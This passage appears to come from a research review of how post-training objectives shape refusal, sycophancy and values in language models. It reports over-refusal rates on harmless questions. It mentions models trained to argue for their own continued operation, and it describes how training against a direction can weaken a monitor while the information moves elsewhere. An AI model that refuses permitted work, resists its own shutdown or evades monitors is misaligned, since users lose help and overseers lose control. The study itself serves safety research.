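All the planned copies learn by SFT, but a model can also learn to refuse from other training objectives. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three objectives in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, starting from the base models each time. One version of each model went through plain SFT. Another learned from replies that reasoned about whether the request was safe before answering. A third learned by odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which uses a preferred response $y^{+}$ and a rejected response $y^{-}$ to each prompt. Its loss is

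$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y^{+})-\beta\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y^{+})}{\text{odds}(y^{-})}\right),$$

where the odds of a response are $p/(1-p)$, with $p$ its average probability per token, and $\beta$ was 0.1.

The two SFT versions used the same 20,000 prompts, 16,000 of them everyday instructions and 4,000 from a safety dataset. ORPO needs rejected responses, so Nguyen and colleagues trained the ORPO version on a separate set of 11,179 preference prompts. Differences between ORPO and the others could therefore come from the data as well as the objective.

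Nguyen and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from each model by contrasting activations on 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions after plain SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Gemma's late layers, for example, the cosine between the plain SFT and ORPO directions fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72. Some similarity is expected because the ORPO loss contains the SFT loss as its first term.

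Reasoning may have changed the direction because the Gemma and Qwen versions trained on reasoning begin every reply with it, whether or not the request is harmful. If the activations come from the end of the prompt, these versions are about to reason at that point, while the others are about to refuse or comply. A direction measured after the reasoning might look more like those of the other versions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in the published examples the Llama version refuses a direct harmful request without reasoning first, and its direction also differed. These directions also represent behaviours rather than the shifts produced by fine-tuning.

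Nguyen and colleagues then patched components, replacing their activations on harmful prompts with those on harmless ones. An effect of 1 means the patch fully restores the response to a harmless prompt. A positive effect means the component supports refusal, and a negative effect means it suppresses refusal.

| Model | Plain SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One attention head in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | Spread over several MLPs |
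| Gemma 2 9B | Similar effects throughout (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLP in layer 39 (−0.44) | Similar effects throughout (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3 8B | MLP in layer 32 (positive) | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

In Qwen, MLPs have the largest effects under all three objectives. Even after ORPO, the strongest attention head has an effect of +0.19, compared with +0.48 for the strongest MLP.

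In Gemma and Qwen, training methods that produced similar directions also relied on similar components. This did not hold in Llama, where plain SFT relied most on an attention head and ORPO on MLPs. Patching effects in Gemma were spread evenly across components, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as redundancy. But if the components could substitute for one another, patching any single one should have had little effect. Yet the effects of just five add up to more than the full effect. The components may instead work in sequence, so that disturbing any of them disturbs refusal. The ranking of components in Gemma was also unstable after plain SFT and ORPO. Rankings from resampled prompts had average correlations with the original of only 0.45 and 0.39, respectively.

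Behaviour followed the directions even less closely. The table gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that each version refused.

| Model | Plain SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Plain SFT and ORPO have the closest directions in every model, but they have the closest refusal rates only in Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, ORPO's refusal rate is closer to that of SFT with reasoning. The objectives also differed in how well the trained models resisted attempts to bypass their refusals.

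Steering worked better in other layers than in those patching had ranked highest. In the plain SFT version of Qwen, steering towards refusal at strength 10 reduced harmful answers from 32.8% to 15.6% in the layers where the refusal direction was longest relative to the activations. In the layers patching had ranked highest, the same strength reduced them only from 31.2% to 29.6%. Neither intervention lowered the general knowledge score much. At strength 20, steering in the layers where the direction was relatively longest reduced harmful answers to 5.6% but also cut the general knowledge score from 59% to 30%.

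Nguyen and colleagues conclude that steering works better in the layers where a model recognises harm than in those where it carries out the refusal. However, their formulas scale the direction by the typical length of the activations, not by its own length. If the steering code does the same, a given strength adds a relatively longer vector in the harm-recognition layers, which they chose because the direction is long there. Steering with equal relative lengths in both sets of layers would remove this advantage.

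Their results also show why every intervention needs a run at strength zero, which ought to change nothing. At strength zero, the ORPO version of Qwen scored 49.5% on general knowledge with the steering code attached to one set of layers and 57.0% with it attached to the other. With code attached for steering a single attention head in Llama, the model sometimes just repeated the question, even at strength zero, so that failure is not evidence about the head. Refusal labels also varied between two runs of the same Gemma model, with 18 of 256 harmless prompts switching from refusal to compliance.

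A cleaner comparison of objectives would train all three versions on the same prompts and preferred answers, with the reasoning and the rejected responses as the only additions. It would also measure each version's refusal direction at the end of the prompt and again just before the final answer. If the direction after SFT with reasoning matched the others at the later point, reasoning would have delayed the decision to refuse without changing how the model represents it.

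## What the answer changes in post-training

Suppose the developer has trained the 36 models and knows which shifts resemble one another and which cause the behaviours. Those results affect what to monitor during training, which behaviours to test afterwards, which examples to remove from the data, and how to correct unwanted behaviours.

### Monitoring a training run

One detector can cover all the behaviours that share a representational shift, but each distinct shift needs its own detector, and each added detector raises the combined false-alarm rate. Ten independent detectors that each flag 2% of harmless checkpoints would together flag about 18% of them ($1-0.98^{10}$).

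Nghiem and colleagues built a single monitor from their seven trait directions. Every ten training steps, it projects the fine-tuning shift onto the directions and gives the seven numbers to a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees. The forest predicts the share of misaligned answers, and the monitor flags the checkpoint if the prediction exceeds 6%.

They fitted one forest per model on the four original datasets, then tested it on three new ones: number sequences with sinister associations, risky financial advice and subtly wrong professional advice. These runs gave 468 checkpoints, and 217 were dangerous according to the models' actual answers. The monitor missed four dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Each alternative below uses the regression method Nghiem and colleagues selected for it.

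| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven alignment traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Main axis of drift only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Length of the whole shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Features from a small SAE | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

They also replaced the seven traits with seven directions that mostly concern style, including formality, verbosity and warmth. That monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, which is not much better than the 43.9% missed with seven random directions. Misalignment therefore involves more than a change of style, and the choice of directions matters a lot. But the length of the shift alone did better than either set, so it is informative even without the shift's direction.

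The 468 checkpoints come from only 36 runs, and 12 of those used the number sequences, which did not make these models misaligned. The matched extreme-sports data are a harder test, because training on the safe replies also moved some of the models a long way. On those data, the monitor missed 6.2% and raised false alarms on 0.9%.

The monitor needs examples of dangerous training, though they can differ from the kind it has to detect. When Nghiem and colleagues left all three harmful-advice datasets out of an enlarged calibration set, the monitor missed 7.6%. When they also left out the replies encouraging dangerous sports, it missed 68.0%. The monitor was trained to predict misaligned answers, so nobody knows whether it would flag a copy that had only learned to flatter, even though sycophancy is one of its seven directions.

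It also gives little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the model crossed the 6% threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. Its main use is to reduce testing. If 10 of 1,000 checkpoints were dangerous, then at the published error rates it would flag about 10 correctly and 20 falsely, and the developer could run the full tests on those 30 checkpoints instead of all 1,000.

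Those rates hold only under conditions close to those used to calibrate the monitor. On full fine-tuning, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of at least 0.92, but missed about 21.5% of the dangerous ones. LoRA drift built up over roughly 60 steps, while full fine-tuning reached its final drift within ten, so a threshold suited to one was wrong for the other. A monitor calibrated on the smaller models transferred well to Phi-4 14B but missed every dangerous checkpoint in Qwen 2.5 14B. Calibrating on runs from that model reduced the misses to 16.4%.

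The monitor failed when training started from an already misaligned model, and recalibration did not restore comparable reliability. Perhaps such a model has little further to shift, so a monitor that measures shift has little to detect. The developer should therefore test the starting model's behaviour directly before trusting any measurement of its shift.

### Can one test stand in for another?

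Results on sycophancy give developers reason not to assume that a model taught to resist false claims has also become less inclined to endorse bad opinions. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. One benchmark measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, another how often it sides with a user's opinion, and a third how often it protects the user's self-image, for instance by validating bad conduct. Each table cell gives the scores for the base model, the model after SFT and the model after preference training.

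| Model | Abandons a correct answer | Sides with an opinion | Protects self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 / 53.4 / 48.0 | 71.4 / 91.8 / 91.8 | 41.2 / 76.6 / 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 / 60.5 / 63.8 | 71.6 / 79.6 / 81.8 | 52.9 / 83.9 / 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 / 50.9 / 45.1 | 72.1 / 84.8 / 92.0 | 47.5 / 74.5 / 73.7 |

In OLMo and Tülu, the first score is lower after SFT than in the base model, while the other two are higher. Whether SFT appears to reduce or increase sycophancy therefore depends on which benchmark a developer uses. Comparisons with base models are less reliable than comparisons between later stages, because base models give more malformed replies. Factual and opinion sycophancy looked separate inside some models, and these results suggest they can also move in opposite directions during ordinary training.

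Other behaviours do seem to move together. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* follows OLMo 3 7B through post-training with 43,960 queries, each of which forces a choice between two of 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. A Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into a score $s_i$ for each value, with

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

Values related to safety rose during SFT and fell during preference training. Much of this could be one change in how readily the model refuses, because for many values a refusal counts as the most favourable reply. When the test was redesigned to avoid refusals, the values still changed together, though less closely, so a broader tendency towards caution may explain the pattern.

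However, the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores. If half the values rise, the other half fall relative to them, even if the model's behaviour on that other half has not changed. Subtracting the average of several shifts produced the same artefact. The developer should check how often the model acts on a value before treating that value's fall in the ranking as a loss.

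Correlated tests also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If changes in $k$ equally reliable tests have an average correlation of $r$, their mean is about as informative as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent tests. Ten tests with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.6. A developer who reports improvement on ten safety benchmarks may have measured little more than a higher refusal rate.

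A behaviour learned in one setting may not carry over to another. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that chat-based alignment training had been enough for models used mainly in chat, but not for models that acted through software tools. Repeating the alignment part of training on a smaller model only slightly reduced misconduct when the model used tools.

Training order can matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained both to refuse unsafe requests and to decline questions they could not answer. Training on safety first produced high rates of safety refusal but substantially reduced general ability and correct answers. The opposite order taught both kinds of refusal without that loss. The cosine between the two refusal shifts, each measured from the original model, does not depend on training order, so it could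 not have been used to predict this difference.

If related behaviours share a signature, the developer can regularly test one of them and test the others when its result changes. If signatures are distinct, every behaviour that matters for release needs its own regular test. Either way, a gain on one behaviour does not establish a gain on another, since a shared component can help one and harm the other.

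### Finding the data that taught sycophancy

The scores from Yang and colleagues also suggest that most of the sycophancy in the models they tested was present before preference training, which many researchers blame for it because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the SFT model already had at least 92% of the preference-trained model's score. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

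Tülu's SFT model has 92% of the later score on the opinion benchmark, but this does not mean that SFT caused 92% of the sycophancy. A model that ignored the user would score about 50, and if only the points above 50 are counted, the SFT model has 83% of the later total. OLMo's SFT model has 95% of the later rate of abandoning correct answers, even though its rate was higher before SFT.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training in the same OLMo model. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 objections. The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time, and this rose to 32% after preference training.

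Both results may be right. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions with four increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the SFT model already gave way about 60% of the time. Preference training may mainly have made the model yield to mild pressure, and their test would not distinguish this from yielding to strong pressure. Scoring only the first rebuttal would show whether this explains the difference. Both groups found that the published Tülu models gave way less often after preference training than after SFT, so preference training does not always raise the rate.

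What matters seems to be who wrote the replies. OLMo's developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on a chosen and a rejected reply $y$ to each prompt $x$ and widens the gap between them in

$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of the reply under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability before DPO, and $\beta$ is a constant. In about half the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the chosen reply and a very small one wrote the rejected reply. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one on the test by Blank and colleagues. After DPO on these pairs alone, the trained model was sycophantic 35% of the time. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced the rate to 0.6%.

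Across 15 pairs of models used to write the replies, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained model's sycophancy rate. SFT on the chosen replies raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, which suggests that the model learned mostly from the contrast between chosen and rejected replies.

Yet the replies contain almost no visible sycophancy. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs involve a user correcting a fact, and the model doesn't give up a correct answer in any of them. Chosen replies agreed with the user's stance in 5.9% of cases and rejected ones in 6.4%. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with another language model as judge and found sycophancy in less than 1% of the data.

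### Why filtering by direction failed

If sycophantic examples have a recognisable signature, the developer should be able to find and remove them. Blank and colleagues computed a vector $v$ by subtracting the SFT model's average activation from the DPO model's, with each model reading its own replies to the test questions. They then scored pair $i$ by the cosine between $v$ and

$$d_i=h_{\text{SFT}}(x_i,y_i^{+})-h_{\text{SFT}}(x_i,y_i^{-}),$$

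the difference between the SFT model's activations on the chosen and rejected replies. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs did not reduce sycophancy. The same method had worked for another behaviour, where Xiao and Aranguri eliminated 63% of a model's compliance with harmful requests that included a distractor by removing 30,000 pairs.

Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the dataset. Suppose each pair pushes the model towards sycophancy by an amount $g_i$, and the result depends on the average $g_i$. Removing the top-ranked pairs lowers this average only if the $g_i$ differ and pairs with larger $g_i$ tend to rank higher. Removal could therefore have failed because all pairs push about equally, or because the ranking by $v$ is poor.

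There is some evidence for both. A separate method scored pairs by how a sycophantic system prompt changed the probabilities of the replies, and it also found no subset much worse than a random one. But $v$ compares two models without subtracting a control, so it includes everything else that DPO changed in such replies, such as length or layout. When Fel and colleagues instead used a sycophancy direction from the SFT model alone, removing 30,000 pairs produced a small but statistically significant reduction. The tokens that most activated their direction still looked much like those that activated a random one, so it was not a clean detector of sycophantic text.

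(Blank and colleagues also found that 75,000 random pairs are enough to reproduce the full effect. This does not settle the matter, because a random sample contains its share of any especially harmful pairs.)

Yang and colleagues projected each SFT and preference example onto the direction that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers to opinion questions. The two kinds of data had similar average scores in two of the three models, and the SFT stage had 7 to 43 times as many examples. In every model, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets. They therefore argue that curation should begin before preference training, though they concede that a high projection does not prove that a dataset causes sycophancy.

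An average projection is a poor predictor of what DPO teaches. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels leaves the average over all replies unchanged, but it cut the sycophancy rate from 35% to 0.6%. A developer needs the difference in projection between the chosen and rejected replies, which was positive in all three of Yang and colleagues' models. For SFT, the corresponding comparison is between the example reply and the reply the model would otherwise have given.

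Comparing the chosen and rejected replies in a preference dataset can wrongly predict how training will change a model. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, training on one such dataset made OLMo less safe, even though the chosen replies were safer than the rejected ones. The chosen replies were still much less safe than OLMo's own. Predictions from activations correlated with the actual changes in values for most of the datasets tested, but the post calls its overall results "somewhat inconclusive", and a general change in refusals may explain much of the predictions' success.

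Filtering can also remove things the developer wants to keep. The highest-scoring datasets in Yang and colleagues' study tend to contain personas and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". If sycophancy and warmth share a direction, removing those examples could make the model colder. If their directions are distinct, filtering with a sycophancy direction found by comparing equally warm examples should preserve warmth. For preference data, Blank and colleagues suggest a more promising remedy, which is to use chosen and rejected replies from models with similar rates of sycophancy.

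### Training against one behaviour

The developer could also change the training instead of the data. Pinpoint tuning, a method from 2024, first locates the components responsible for sycophancy and then fine-tunes only those. It suits behaviours that have their own components. If the same attention heads also support refusal, changing them could affect both behaviours, and the earlier patching results give no general rule for predicting in which direction. As with steering, the best layer for detecting a behaviour may be the wrong one to intervene on. Jain and colleagues found that ablating the subspace for a mode of agreement had an effect about 80 times larger a few layers after the layer where the modes were most distinct than at that layer itself.

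Fel and colleagues, from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed a method that leaves all the weights free to change. During DPO they add a penalty,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\nabla_z s\cdot v)(z\cdot v)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $z$ is the activation, $v$ now their sycophancy direction and $s$ the model's preference for the chosen reply over the rejected one. The first factor measures how strongly that preference responds to a change along $v$, and the second measures how much of $v$ the activation contains. The penalty is small if either is small, so a model can satisfy it by ceasing to use the direction or by ceasing to represent it.

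In OLMo 3 7B, the penalty kept sycophancy near the SFT level while preserving nearly all of DPO's gains on six benchmarks. It also worked in 13B and 32B models. Filtering the data lost about as much of DPO's benefit as lowering the learning rate did. Having a good direction was not enough, since two other penalties built from the same direction did not work well.

This method is safe for other behaviours only if they do not rely on $v$. The six benchmarks measure capabilities, so the developer would still need to test refusal, warmth and agreement with true claims. If flattery and warmth shared the direction $v$, the developer would have to decide how much warmth to lose and adjust the strength $\lambda$ accordingly.

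Training against a direction can also weaken a monitor that uses it. After training with the penalty, the original direction's AUROC for sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, although a newly fitted probe still detected sycophancy perfectly. In image classifiers, Fel and colleagues found that the network moved the penalised information to a new direction when they kept $v$ fixed, so they recomputed $v$ during training. The developer should refit the monitor afterwards and judge success by the model's behaviour, because the penalty trains the model to produce a low reading on the old direction.

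### Teaching the reason for a behaviour

Examples alone may not determine how the model should generalise. A model that sees polite refusals of chemistry questions could learn something about chemistry, about danger or about politeness. To address this, Anthropic has proposed adding a stage before fine-tuning in which the model reads documents that explain its intended principles. A related idea, from the full report on *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), is to include the reason for a behaviour in the training examples.

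de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested this with a deliberately trivial behaviour. They trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects.

| Training replies | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Boxed solutions only | 10.3% |
| The same, preceded by "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}" | 94.5% |
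| The same, without training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| Boxed solutions preceded by a neutral sentence | 62.5% |

The neutral sentence says only that the question comes from a larger set of problems, so its effect has nothing to do with reasons. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for the effect. Other filler sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%. The stated policy was still clearly the best, but anyone comparing it only with the bare examples would have credited the reason with the whole 84-point increase.

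The trained model writes the sentence about boxes and may then simply do what it says. Adding the sentence by hand to the start of a reply also made boxing more likely. This kind of "reason" is closer to a reminder, and may work only as long as the model keeps writing it.

They also trained Qwen3.5 4B to show concern for animals or to argue for its own continued operation. Training on replies with more explicit reasons produced stronger behaviour than training on replies with the characteristic reasons removed. The latter still contained practical reasons, so the experiment compares different kinds of reasons rather than the presence and absence of reasons. Safety data often contain reasons already. For example, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that most refusals in a sample from one safety-training dataset continued with a rationale.

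Qwen lost more accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, when trained on replies that GPT-4.1 had rewritten with reasons than when trained on its own rewrites, but its own rewrites taught the behaviour less strongly. In a separate experiment with Qwen3 32B, mixing the model's own answers to unrelated questions into the training data recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the trained behaviour. Training on those answers afterwards instead weakened the behaviour, and later harmless SFT could erase it.

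If flattery and refusal have distinct signatures, examples of one are unlikely to teach the other, but a reason that covers both might connect them. To test the effect of giving a reason, the developer could train one copy of the model on replies that correct false claims, with the reason that an honest answer serves the user even when it is unwelcome, and check whether it also stops praising bad work. A second copy would train on the same replies with a neutral sentence of the same length in place of the reason. If only the first copy changes on both behaviours, the developer could compare its shifts in representation with those of copies trained on each behaviour separately. This would show whether the reason brought the signatures together or produced the same behaviour in another way.

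If behaviours already share signatures, reasons are less necessary, but they may spread a mistake further. For example, a reason such as "I always put the user's feelings first" could turn a narrow lesson in tact into general flattery.

### From findings to actions

A developer who wrongly assumes that behaviours share a representational signature may skip the one test that would have caught a problem. This is a more serious mistake than wrongly treating the behaviours as separate, which leads to redundant detectors and tests. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence before dropping a test than before adding one.

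| Finding | Action | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Several unwanted behaviours share a shift that the controls lack | Use one monitor, calibrated on several kinds of harmful run; an alarm triggers all the related tests | A behaviour with a different shift reaches users unnoticed |
| Each behaviour has its own shift | Build a detector and a regular test for each | Redundant work and more false alarms |
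| Most of the shift also appears in the controls | Monitor what remains after removing the common part | If the controls learned the behaviour too, subtraction hides it |
| The shift for one behaviour depends on the format of the data | Calibrate and test separately on chat, code and tool use | Extra calibration runs and tests |
| A small part of the data teaches the behaviour | Remove it, retrain, and compare with removing as many random examples | Useful data lost while the behaviour remains |
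| The whole dataset teaches it a little | Change which models write the replies, or penalise reliance on the direction during training | A more expensive training run, and possible damage to related behaviours and to the monitor |
| Two behaviours depend on the same components | Avoid updating those components alone unless tests cover both behaviours | A cheap and precise correction goes unused |
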